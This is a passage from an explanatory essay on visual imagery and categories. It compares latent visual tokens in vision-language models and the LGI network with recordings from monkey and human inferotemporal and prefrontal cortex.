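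Neither result rules out picture-like representations. Extra reasoning steps could also give a model more time to work on an internal picture, and o3 may have been misled by bad drawings, since image generators are poor at combining shapes exactly as instructed. The developers of the best models don't disclose how those models are built. The results are better evidence against the assumption that only a system with internal pictures could do well.

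Some of the human results suggest the same thing. People who reported more vivid mental images did not score higher. One of the 100 participants reported no mental imagery and had the fifth-highest score, though a single case is weak evidence.

### What a correct name leaves open

A system can turn a 9 into a 6 in several formats. It might store a grid of pixels and rotate the grid. It might instead store a few coordinates, with the loop centred at $(0, 1)$ and the stem ending at $(0, -1)$. A half turn changes the sign of every coordinate,

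$$(x, y) \mapsto (-x, -y),$$

so the loop is now at $(0,-1)$ and the stem ends at $(0, 1)$, which describes a 6. A language model could do this calculation in writing. A system could even store nothing but the word "nine" and a rule that a half turn changes "nine" to "six". It would then give the right answer without representing any shape.

The umbrella is harder to explain with a stored rule, because nobody learns in advance what a turned D on a J looks like. Recognizing it requires some record of the geometry, but coordinates would work as well as a picture. Finke and colleagues point out that their argument does not depend on pictures in the head.

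In *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models* (McCarty and Morales, 2026), people and the best models had similar average scores but often failed on different sequences, and the models agreed with one another more than people did. These differences make it less likely that people and models solve the task in the same way. For people, recordings from neurons active during imagery are more direct evidence about its format than the names they give the imagined figures.

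For LGI, we have evidence about the format beyond its answer. Its decoder drew an upside-down 9 from the predicted V3 vector, so that vector contained the shape and not merely the word "nine" or "six". But this is evidence about V3, while Qi and Wu's conclusion was about AIT.

### Models that generate visual tokens while reasoning

Some recent vision-language models have a closer counterpart to LGI's imagined vector. Before answering, they generate a short sequence of vectors, called latent visual tokens, that are meant to represent an imagined image. A language model normally converts its final vector into a word and uses that word as its next input. In latent mode, it uses the vector itself as the next input, typically 6 to 12 times, and then returns to writing text.

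Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, explain how four such models learn to do this. Each training example comes with a helper image, often an enlarged part of the original picture. In the simplest method, a frozen vision encoder processes the helper image, and averaging reduces the result to $K$ target vectors $z^*_1, \dots, z^*_K$. If the model generates $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_K$, the training loss is

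$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(\hat z_k, z^*_k),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ penalises wrong words, $\ell$ measures the distance between two vectors and $\gamma$ sets how much that distance counts. LGI's training was similar in that its PFC also learned to predict both a symbol and the visual vector of a real picture.

The models answer some visual questions better after this training, but that doesn't show that they use what the tokens contain. The obvious test is to ablate the tokens, replacing them with zeros, noise or tokens from an unrelated picture, and check whether the answers get worse.

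The four models mostly don't use the information in the tokens meant to serve as an inner image. One of them, LanteRn, answered 83 per cent of questions correctly on a test set similar to its training data. It still scored 82 per cent with every replacement for the tokens that Viveiros and colleagues tried, including leaving them out. Giving it the correct target vectors did not help. On two other benchmarks, every model had at least one uninformative replacement that changed its accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

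Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, reached the same conclusion with an even cruder replacement, setting every latent token in a model called Monet to the same vector. Its accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others. They also used the latent tokens as the only visual input for 30 new questions about the same parts of the pictures. Monet did worse than models that guessed from the question text alone, though it answered 77 per cent correctly when it had the pictures.

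### Why the contents matter so little

One explanation is the training data. If the helper image only enlarges part of a picture that the model can already use, the model gains little from relying on the tokens. Viveiros and colleagues tested this by masking the relevant part of the original picture during training. The resulting model scored 75 per cent with the correct tokens and 59 to 61 per cent with uninformative ones, so it had learned to use the tokens.

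They then trained LanteRn on rotation. Each question showed a block figure before and after a turn, and the model had to choose which of four pictures showed a second figure after the same turn. The helper image demonstrated the rotation.

| Latent tokens in the rotation task | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Correct tokens from the helper image | 86 |
| The model's own | 33 |
| From an unrelated helper image | 30 |
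| Noise | 26 |
| Zeros | 25 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent. A version trained with placeholders instead of visual tokens scored 34 per cent, the same as the model with its own tokens. The model could therefore use a good "imagined" rotation but could not produce one.

The tokens that these models generate also vary little between inputs, so they can't carry much information about the picture. On the rotation task, the average cosine similarity between LanteRn's tokens for different questions was 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Li and colleagues found that tokens from quite different pictures and tasks were nearly the same, and became more alike as the model generated more of them.

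But Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, found that more varied tokens do not solve the problem. They developed a training method, MVH, whose targets combine a summary of the whole image with details relevant to the question. Its tokens had an average similarity of 0.68 across pictures, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for two older methods, and MVH was more accurate than either. Even so, replacing the tokens' contents changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points in any of the six models tested.

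Guo and colleagues also removed the picture and inserted the tokens the same model had generated with the picture present. In one version of MVH, accuracy was 84.5 per cent with the picture, 22.8 per cent without it and 27.6 per cent with only the tokens. The tokens recovered about 8 per cent of the lost accuracy, though the sample was small. When they inserted tokens from another question, the model gave that question's answer 5 to 13 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected by chance.

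In at least some of these models, the benefit comes from the pair of special markers that open and close the run of tokens. Guo and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens but not without them. Given only the markers, with nothing between them, most versions of MVH and ILVR (one of the older methods) still answered 78 to 100 per cent of these questions correctly. Erasing the markers' vectors lowered accuracy by 59 and 65 percentage points in two models, which tended to get stuck generating one run of tokens after another. In Monet it made almost no difference.

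The markers seem to make some models process the image differently. MVH and ILVR concentrated their attention on fewer parts of the image while generating latent tokens than while answering. It is less clear that these were the right parts, because forcing equally narrow attention onto random parts worked about as well.

All three studies found that the contents of the tokens have little effect on the answers of existing models. Viveiros and colleagues want training tasks in which the helper image adds something that is hard to get from the original. Li and colleagues would rather have the model imagine in words. They replaced Monet's helper images with written descriptions of what those images showed, and the resulting model beat Monet by 4.0 and 4.9 percentage points on two benchmarks, so text worked better than an attempt at a picture, as it did with o3 and the umbrella.

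### Does training on images help a model visualise text?

A vision-language model might also form something like an image without special tokens, just because it has learned from pictures. *A failure of Imagination* tests this with short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums. Each program lists the coordinates of every line in random order, and the model has to say how many shapes of each kind there are. The vision-language models do well when given the finished drawing, but with only the program they have to work out which lines belong together and what angles they form.

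The study compares two vision-language models, from the Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral families, with the text-only models they were built from. Given only the program, the vision-language models did about as badly as their text-only counterparts. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not bring the results up to the level reached with drawings.

Probes gave similar results. One set estimated the number of shapes from the models' activations for the program. Another tested how well those activations could be matched to the activations of DINOv2, an image-only encoder, for the corresponding drawing. Both worked far better than on a language model with random weights, so the activations contained some visual structure. But the models trained on images had no more of it than the text-only models, which suggests that it came from learning language.

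The missing ability can be trained, at least for this task. The study trained a copy of Qwen 2.5 VL to reproduce, from the program alone, the activations that the original model produced from the drawing. Nothing in the training mentioned counting, and each drawing had at most four shapes. Afterwards, the copy was better at counting shapes from the program, even with up to eight shapes.

These results fit McCarty and Morales's view that a language model's success with imagined letters need not come from visual training, but they don't confirm it, because the models that beat people on the umbrella task are different and much stronger.

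### What LGI had to rely on

In most of the latent-token experiments, the model could still use the original picture when it answered. In LGI, the imagined digit was the only visual source for the answer, in both the full loop and the short cut. LGI is therefore more like the model trained with part of the picture masked, which did come to rely on its tokens. Guo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for networks that restrict access to the image while answering.

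This makes it likely that LGI's answer depended on the imagined vector and not on the PFC's memory of the earlier commands, but Qi and Wu did not test this. After the rotation, one could replace the imagined vector with that of an ordinary 3 and then give the command "this is". If LGI answered "3", the name would depend on the imagined vector. If it still answered "6", the name would have come from memory, and we would learn almost nothing from the demonstration about what AIT encodes.

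## Recordings from brains: features in visual cortex, categories further on?

Qi and Wu named AIT after a part of the brain, the front of the inferotemporal cortex, so recordings from neurons offer another way to examine their account. If brains work as they suggested, inferotemporal neurons should respond to an object's features, and only areas beyond the visual cortex should sort objects into categories. Recordings from monkeys and people partly support this, but the boundary between features and categories is much less sharp than the 2019 paper implies.

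### Reading categories from inferotemporal neurons

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, showed two monkeys 77 grey-scale pictures from eight groups: toys, foods, human faces, monkey faces, hands and other body parts, vehicles, box outlines, and cats and dogs. The monkeys only had to watch the screen. The researchers recorded from more than 300 sites, mostly one after another, and pooled the results as if they had recorded all the sites at once. A linear classifier received the number of spikes (electrical pulses) at each site between 100 and 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

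| Recording sites | Which of the eight groups? | Which of the 77 pictures? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 49 |
| 256 | 94 | 72 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 1.3 |

With spikes from a single window of 12.5 milliseconds, in which a site produced 0.18 spikes on average, the classifier still chose the right group 70 per cent of the time. The window came about an eighth of a second after the picture appeared. A signal had little time to travel to the prefrontal cortex and back by then, so the category information probably didn't come from there.

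Two checks make it unlikely that the classifier had memorised the pictures. Its accuracy fell only slightly when Hung and colleagues trained it on 70 per cent of the pictures and tested it on the rest, but fell a good deal when they replaced the eight groups with random sets of objects. The second check resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task and suggests that the neurons respond similarly to members of the real groups. But human faces also look alike, as do box outlines, so the neurons could produce this result by responding to shape.

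The readout also worked when the pictures changed in size or position. Using recordings from 71 other sites, the researchers trained the classifier on pictures of one size at the centre of gaze, then tested it on pictures that were half or twice as large or shifted to the side. Accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent. Hung and colleagues note that a readout from V1 would not hold up under such changes.

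Class identity is therefore readable and fairly stable in the inferotemporal cortex, at least for these changes. The experiment did not test whether the monkeys' brains use this information, and the researchers note that the brain may not read it out the way their classifier does.

### Position, size and pose from the same neurons

Hung and colleagues could also read an object's position and size from the same recordings, though only coarsely. How useful a site was for reading category had little relation to how useful it was for reading position or size.

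In *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) compared such readouts at two stages of the visual pathway. They used 5,760 pictures of 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories, including boats, chairs and faces. The objects' position, size and angle varied at random, more in some sets of pictures than in others. Each object appeared against an unrelated photograph, so the background gave no clue to its category. The researchers recorded from 126 sites in V4, a middle stage of the pathway, and more in the inferotemporal cortex.

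Position, pose, size, perimeter and aspect ratio were all easier to read from the later area, inferotemporal cortex, than from the earlier one, and the inferotemporal readouts were about as accurate as people. This is evidence against the idea that the visual system gradually discards everything except what an object is.

The processing that separates the chair from its background probably makes both its category and its position easier to read. Neurons in early areas respond to edges at precise positions, but a busy background also has edges, and knowing where every edge is does not directly give the position of the chair.

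Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial network trained only to categorise photographs. Of all its layers, the top hidden layer gave the best readout of every property they tested. But Mason and colleagues found that information about pose usually peaked in the middle layers of their vision encoders, so the pattern does not hold for all artificial networks.

Orientation, which distinguishes a 6 from a 9, also remains available at the top of the pathway. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) decoded it from brain imaging of macaques at every stage from V1 to the inferotemporal cortex, though with varying accuracy. The parts of the inferotemporal cortex that responded to orientation were not selective for complex objects, so orientation and object class may both be available there, but partly in different places.

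In the inferotemporal cortex, a simple readout can recover both the features of an image and the identity of the object. Qi and Wu contrasted the two as if a layer had to encode one or the other.

### Cats, dogs and the boundary between them

The best case for a division of labour comes from experiments in which visual similarity and category conflict. David Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort computer-made blends of three cats and three dogs, mixed in steps of 20 percentage points. A picture that was more than half cat counted as a cat. A 60 per cent cat was therefore more similar to a 60 per cent dog, which belonged to the other category, than to a pure cat.

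In each trial, a monkey saw a picture for 600 milliseconds, waited one second and then saw another picture. It had to release a lever if both belonged to the same category. Because the correct response depended on whether the categories matched, neither category was tied to a particular movement, so neural activity that distinguished cats from dogs could not simply be preparation for a movement.

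In a 2003 study, Freedman and colleagues recorded from 443 inferotemporal and 525 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. They concluded that inferotemporal cortex was more involved in analysing the picture on the screen, and prefrontal cortex more involved in signalling its category and keeping that in memory.

McKee, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2014), in *Task Dependence of Visual and Category Representations*, analysed part of these data together with recordings from another monkey. For each neuron, they computed an index from the average difference in firing between pictures in different categories, $B$, and between pictures in the same category, $W$:

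$$\text{category index} = \frac{B - W}{B + W} .$$

Suppose a neuron fires 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 times per second as the picture changes step by step from pure cat to pure dog. Its rate changes by 2 at every step, whether or not the step crosses the category boundary, so its index is 0. A neuron that fires 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20 times per second has an index of 1. A threshold of 15 separates cats from dogs perfectly for both neurons, but only the second neuron groups the pictures by category rather than by likeness. The first neuron corresponds to the shape unit $a$ in the imaginary layers discussed earlier, and the second to the label unit $c$.

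Real neurons came nowhere near an index of 1 on average:

| Average category index | While sorting | While only looking |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal neurons | 0.063 | −0.026 |
| Inferotemporal neurons | 0.013 | −0.001 |

Only the value of 0.063 differed significantly from zero. Some prefrontal neurons had much higher values, around 0.4, and responded almost like the second neuron in the example. The responses of inferotemporal neurons tended to vary more among pictures of the same category.

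The recordings in the right-hand column come closest to Qi and Wu's account. The prefrontal neurons marked the boundary when the monkeys had to sort the pictures, but showed no measurable sign of it when the monkeys only looked at the same pictures for juice. LGI's PFC may likewise have assigned a digit to a class only when the command "this is" called for a name.

But category can be readable even when the index is low. McKee and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on neural responses to some of the cats and dogs and tested it on responses to blends of the others. It performed above chance in both areas, even when the monkeys were only looking at the images. The researchers concluded that the inferotemporal cortex contains information about category, but in a graded form that does not explicitly mark the boundary.

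*Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2001) provides stronger evidence about the prefrontal cortex. Freedman and colleagues assigned the same pictures to new categories and retrained a monkey on them. Prefrontal activity then reflected the new categories. The shapes had not changed, so shape alone can't explain the activity, whereas it could when a 9 turns into a 6.

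### What the reanalysis found

*Dynamic Population Coding of Category Information in Inferior Temporal and Prefrontal Cortex* (Meyers, Freedman and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the 2003 recordings. The original analysis had examined neurons one at a time and averaged their activity over long periods. The new one gave a linear classifier the activity of 256 neurons in 150-millisecond windows. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

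| What the classifier had to identify | Inferotemporal | Prefrontal | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 42 pictures came first | 17.5 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Category of the first picture, 225 ms after it appeared | 92.0 | 81.3 | 50 |
| The same, 425 ms after it appeared | 82.1 | 82.0 | 50 |
| The same, during the wait | 56.6 | 66.7 | 50 |
| The same, once the second picture was visible | 77.9 | 88.4 | 50 |
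| Whether the two categories matched | 60.5 | 92.3 | 50 |

At first, category was easier to read from the inferotemporal cortex than from the prefrontal cortex. Much of this advantage came from visual detail. A classifier can tell cats from dogs by their ears if the training and test pictures show the same ears.

Meyers and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on blends dominated by two of the cats and two of the dogs, and tested it on blends dominated by the remaining cat and dog. They called the category information that the classifier could still read out "abstract". The two areas had about equal amounts of it while the first picture was visible, but the prefrontal cortex had more during the wait and the decision.

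This goes against a simple version of the division of labour, in which the visual cortex supplies features and the prefrontal cortex alone turns them into categories. There are several ways to explain the inferotemporal result:

- The three cats may resemble one another more than they resemble the dogs. A computer model of object recognition suggested that they do, but too weakly to account for the neural data.
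- The prefrontal cortex may send category information back. The recordings showed no clear difference in timing between the areas, but a delay across a single connection could be too short to detect.
- Months of training may have changed the inferotemporal neurons themselves.

Meyers and colleagues point out that one could test the first explanation by moving the category boundary while recording from the inferotemporal cortex, as Freedman and colleagues did with the prefrontal cortex. If inferotemporal activity followed the new boundary, likeness could not be the whole explanation.

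Even the prefrontal cortex did not contain a fixed pattern for "cat". At any given moment, the 16 most informative neurons carried nearly all the abstract category information available from 256, but this set of neurons changed over time. A classifier trained on prefrontal activity from one part of the trial did poorly on activity from another. A constant label, like the one Qi and Wu may have found missing in AIT, would be hard to find in the prefrontal cortex too.

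### A difference of degree

In later work the two areas still differ, but it is hard to assign features to one and categories to the other. Several studies support the view that inferotemporal activity mainly follows shape. In *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure*, Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) found that similarity in shape explained the responses of inferotemporal neurons better than shared meaning did. Bougou and colleagues separated shape from category in recordings from patients and also found that responses mostly followed shape, although responses to animals showed some grouping by category.

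Other results depend on whether researchers examine single cells or populations. Tanaka (2017), in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, reports that single cells in monkeys respond to moderately complex visual features. But across 674 cells and 1,084 pictures, objects of the same category tended to produce similar patterns of activity. These findings are compatible, since objects of one category often share features. *Cortical mechanisms of sensory learning and object recognition*, a 2008 review, likewise describes inferotemporal cells that respond preferentially to many members of a category, though not equally to all of them.

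Brain imaging in people shows a stronger role for category. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) used pictures in which shape and category varied separately, and measured how well each explained the similarities between activity patterns. The score for shape fell from 18 per cent in V1 to 10 per cent at the front of the ventral temporal cortex, while the score for category rose from −6 to 40 per cent. This region, on the underside of the temporal lobe, is still part of the visual system, so grouping by category seems to emerge before the signal leaves visual cortex. However, imaging pools the activity of very many neurons, so these scores are hard to compare with recordings from single cells.

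Some evidence also suggests that the brain uses inferotemporal activity to sort images into categories. *Neural signature of the perceptual decision in the neural population responses* (2022) compared monkeys sorting ambiguous pictures of bodies and objects with monkeys only looking at them. Inferotemporal neurons carried more category information during sorting than during passive viewing, but only when the monkeys sorted correctly. The increase was largest for the most ambiguous pictures.

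Removing the tissue is a more direct test. The inferotemporal cortex has two main parts, TEO and, one step further on, TE. *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning* (2025) reports that monkeys sorted pictures only slightly worse after losing either part on both sides of the brain, but that losing both parts caused a severe and lasting impairment. This suggests that the two work partly in parallel and that each can partly stand in for the other, much like the backup routes in Qwen3-VL. *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE* (2018) compared monkeys without TE, monkeys without the neighbouring rhinal cortex and unoperated monkeys on blends of cats and dogs. It concludes that this kind of visual processing depends on TE, not on the rhinal cortex.

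These operations, like deleting an object's tokens from LLaVA, remove shape information along with any category information. A monkey might therefore fail because later areas no longer receive the shape information they need to categorize the object.

The parietal cortex is another candidate, besides the prefrontal cortex, for a place beyond the visual pathway where categories form. *Feedback from human posterior parietal cortex enables visuospatial category representations* cites a report that category signals in the parietal cortex of monkeys are stronger, earlier and more reliable than those in the prefrontal cortex. None of these recordings tests the middle temporal gyrus, which *Visualizing and Understanding Vision System* proposed in 2020 as a possible place for digit identity. A monkey that releases a lever for "same category" is also not producing a name, and the brain areas that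 link an object to a word may be different from those that categorize it.

### Neurons active during seeing and imagining

LGI named a digit that it had imagined, so recordings made during imagery are a closer comparison. Varun Wadia and colleagues published such recordings in *Science* in April 2026, in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex*. The 16 participants were patients who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. According to the Simons Foundation, which helped fund the work, the researchers recorded from nearly 1,000 neurons while the patients viewed 500 pictures of things such as planes, animals and musical instruments. The patients then imagined some of the same objects.

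Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) describes the neurons' responses to seen objects as a "distributed axis code", which earlier work had found in monkeys. Each neuron encodes one direction in a space of visual features. If $f(x)$ is the list of features of picture $x$, a simple version for neuron $i$ is

$$r_i(x) \approx w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the neuron's preferred direction. Its firing changes as an object moves along that direction and stays the same when the object changes only in directions at right angles to it.

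About 40 per cent of the neurons became active again during imagery, with responses similar to those during viewing. The researchers could therefore use the code they had learned from seen pictures to reconstruct what a patient was imagining. In LGI's terms, imagery activated high-level visual neurons and did not only produce a verbal description of the object elsewhere.

This code does not contain a neuron for "bird" or "saxophone" as such, which sounds like the untangled features that Qi and Wu had in mind. But a readout could still recover a category from it. Suppose that a weighted sum of features, $v \cdot f(x)$, separates birds from everything else. If one can build $v$ from the neurons' preferred directions, so that $v = \sum_i c_i w_i$, then

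$$\sum_i c_i\, r_i(x) \approx v \cdot f(x) + \sum_i c_i b_i .$$

The last term is a constant, so a weighted sum of the neurons' firing separates birds as well as the features do. Whether category is readable depends on which features the neurons encode. The axis code alone does not establish that category is readable or that later areas read it out.

When the researchers picked the wrong object from their collection for a reconstruction, it was often close to the right one, such as a different pair of headphones, or a pot instead of a teacup. Wadia notes that the wrong guesses had similar features, such as the same basic shape, which may mean that the recorded activity encodes features. But a pot and a teacup are also both kitchenware, so the mistakes could also reflect category. A better test would use pairs that share a shape but not a category, like Bougou and colleagues' owl and bunch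 of grapes.

Imagery may involve meaning as well as appearance. *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery*, a 2026 review, warns that activity in this region can partly reflect semantic or remembered associations, especially when a task does not require a detailed image. In an imaging study, *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex* (2016), brain activity related to what people associate with an object was more similar between seeing and imagining than activity related to the object's real-world size. Wadia says his group's analysis showed that the reactivation was visual.

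### How imagery differs from weak vision

A shared code doesn't mean that imagining an object produces the same activity as seeing it. A common theory holds that imagery is simply weaker. If $v$ is the pattern of activity when a person sees an object and $m$ the pattern when they imagine it, this theory predicts $m = \alpha v$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Saha Roy, Breedlove and colleagues (2025), in *A transformation from vision to imagery in the human brain*, allowed a more general relation,

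$$m \approx T v ,$$

where $T$ can also remove some directions of activity and turn others. They estimated $T$ for several visual areas from two sets of high-resolution brain scans.

In early visual cortex, imagery used half as many dimensions as vision, and they pointed in different directions from those used in vision. The imagery dimensions alone accounted for only 25 to 50 per cent of the variance in activity for seen pictures. They still encoded the main visual features, but coarsely.

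Wadia and colleagues recorded from individual neurons further along the pathway, where a code learned from vision could also identify imagined objects. This result is compatible with that of Saha Roy and colleagues if imagery resembles vision more closely in later areas. The methods differ too much to establish this, however, because Saha Roy and colleagues measured blood flow across whole areas.

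LGI's imagery probably differed from vision much less, because its training targets came from real pictures. In a brain, a readout that relies on dimensions missing from imagery could identify a figure when it is seen but not when it is imagined. This might be one reason people find some imagined figures hard to rename, although neither study tested it. The patients imagined only static, two-dimensional pictures they had already seen, and the published accounts describe no task that required them to mentally rotate an object and name the result.

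### From brain areas to layers of a network

These findings concern a brain area that shares its name with LGI's top visual layer, AIT. The name is an analogy, not evidence that the two encode the same things. AIT learned to reconstruct pictures of single digits without names or rewards. The monkeys in the cat-dog experiments had a lifetime of visual experience and long training on those two categories, which may have changed their inferotemporal cortex. Even if their neurons encode "cat", it doesn't follow that AIT encodes "six", and a lack of digit classes in AIT would not be evidence against categories in the inferotemporal cortex.

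To connect a layer with a brain area, researchers have to compare how the two respond to the same pictures. Yamins, Hong and colleagues did this in 2014 for a network trained to categorise objects. Predictions of inferotemporal responses improved through the later layers up to the top one, while the middle layers predicted V4 responses best. Qi and Wu report no such comparison for LGI. Even a close match would show only that the layer and the brain area respond alike to the pictures tested.
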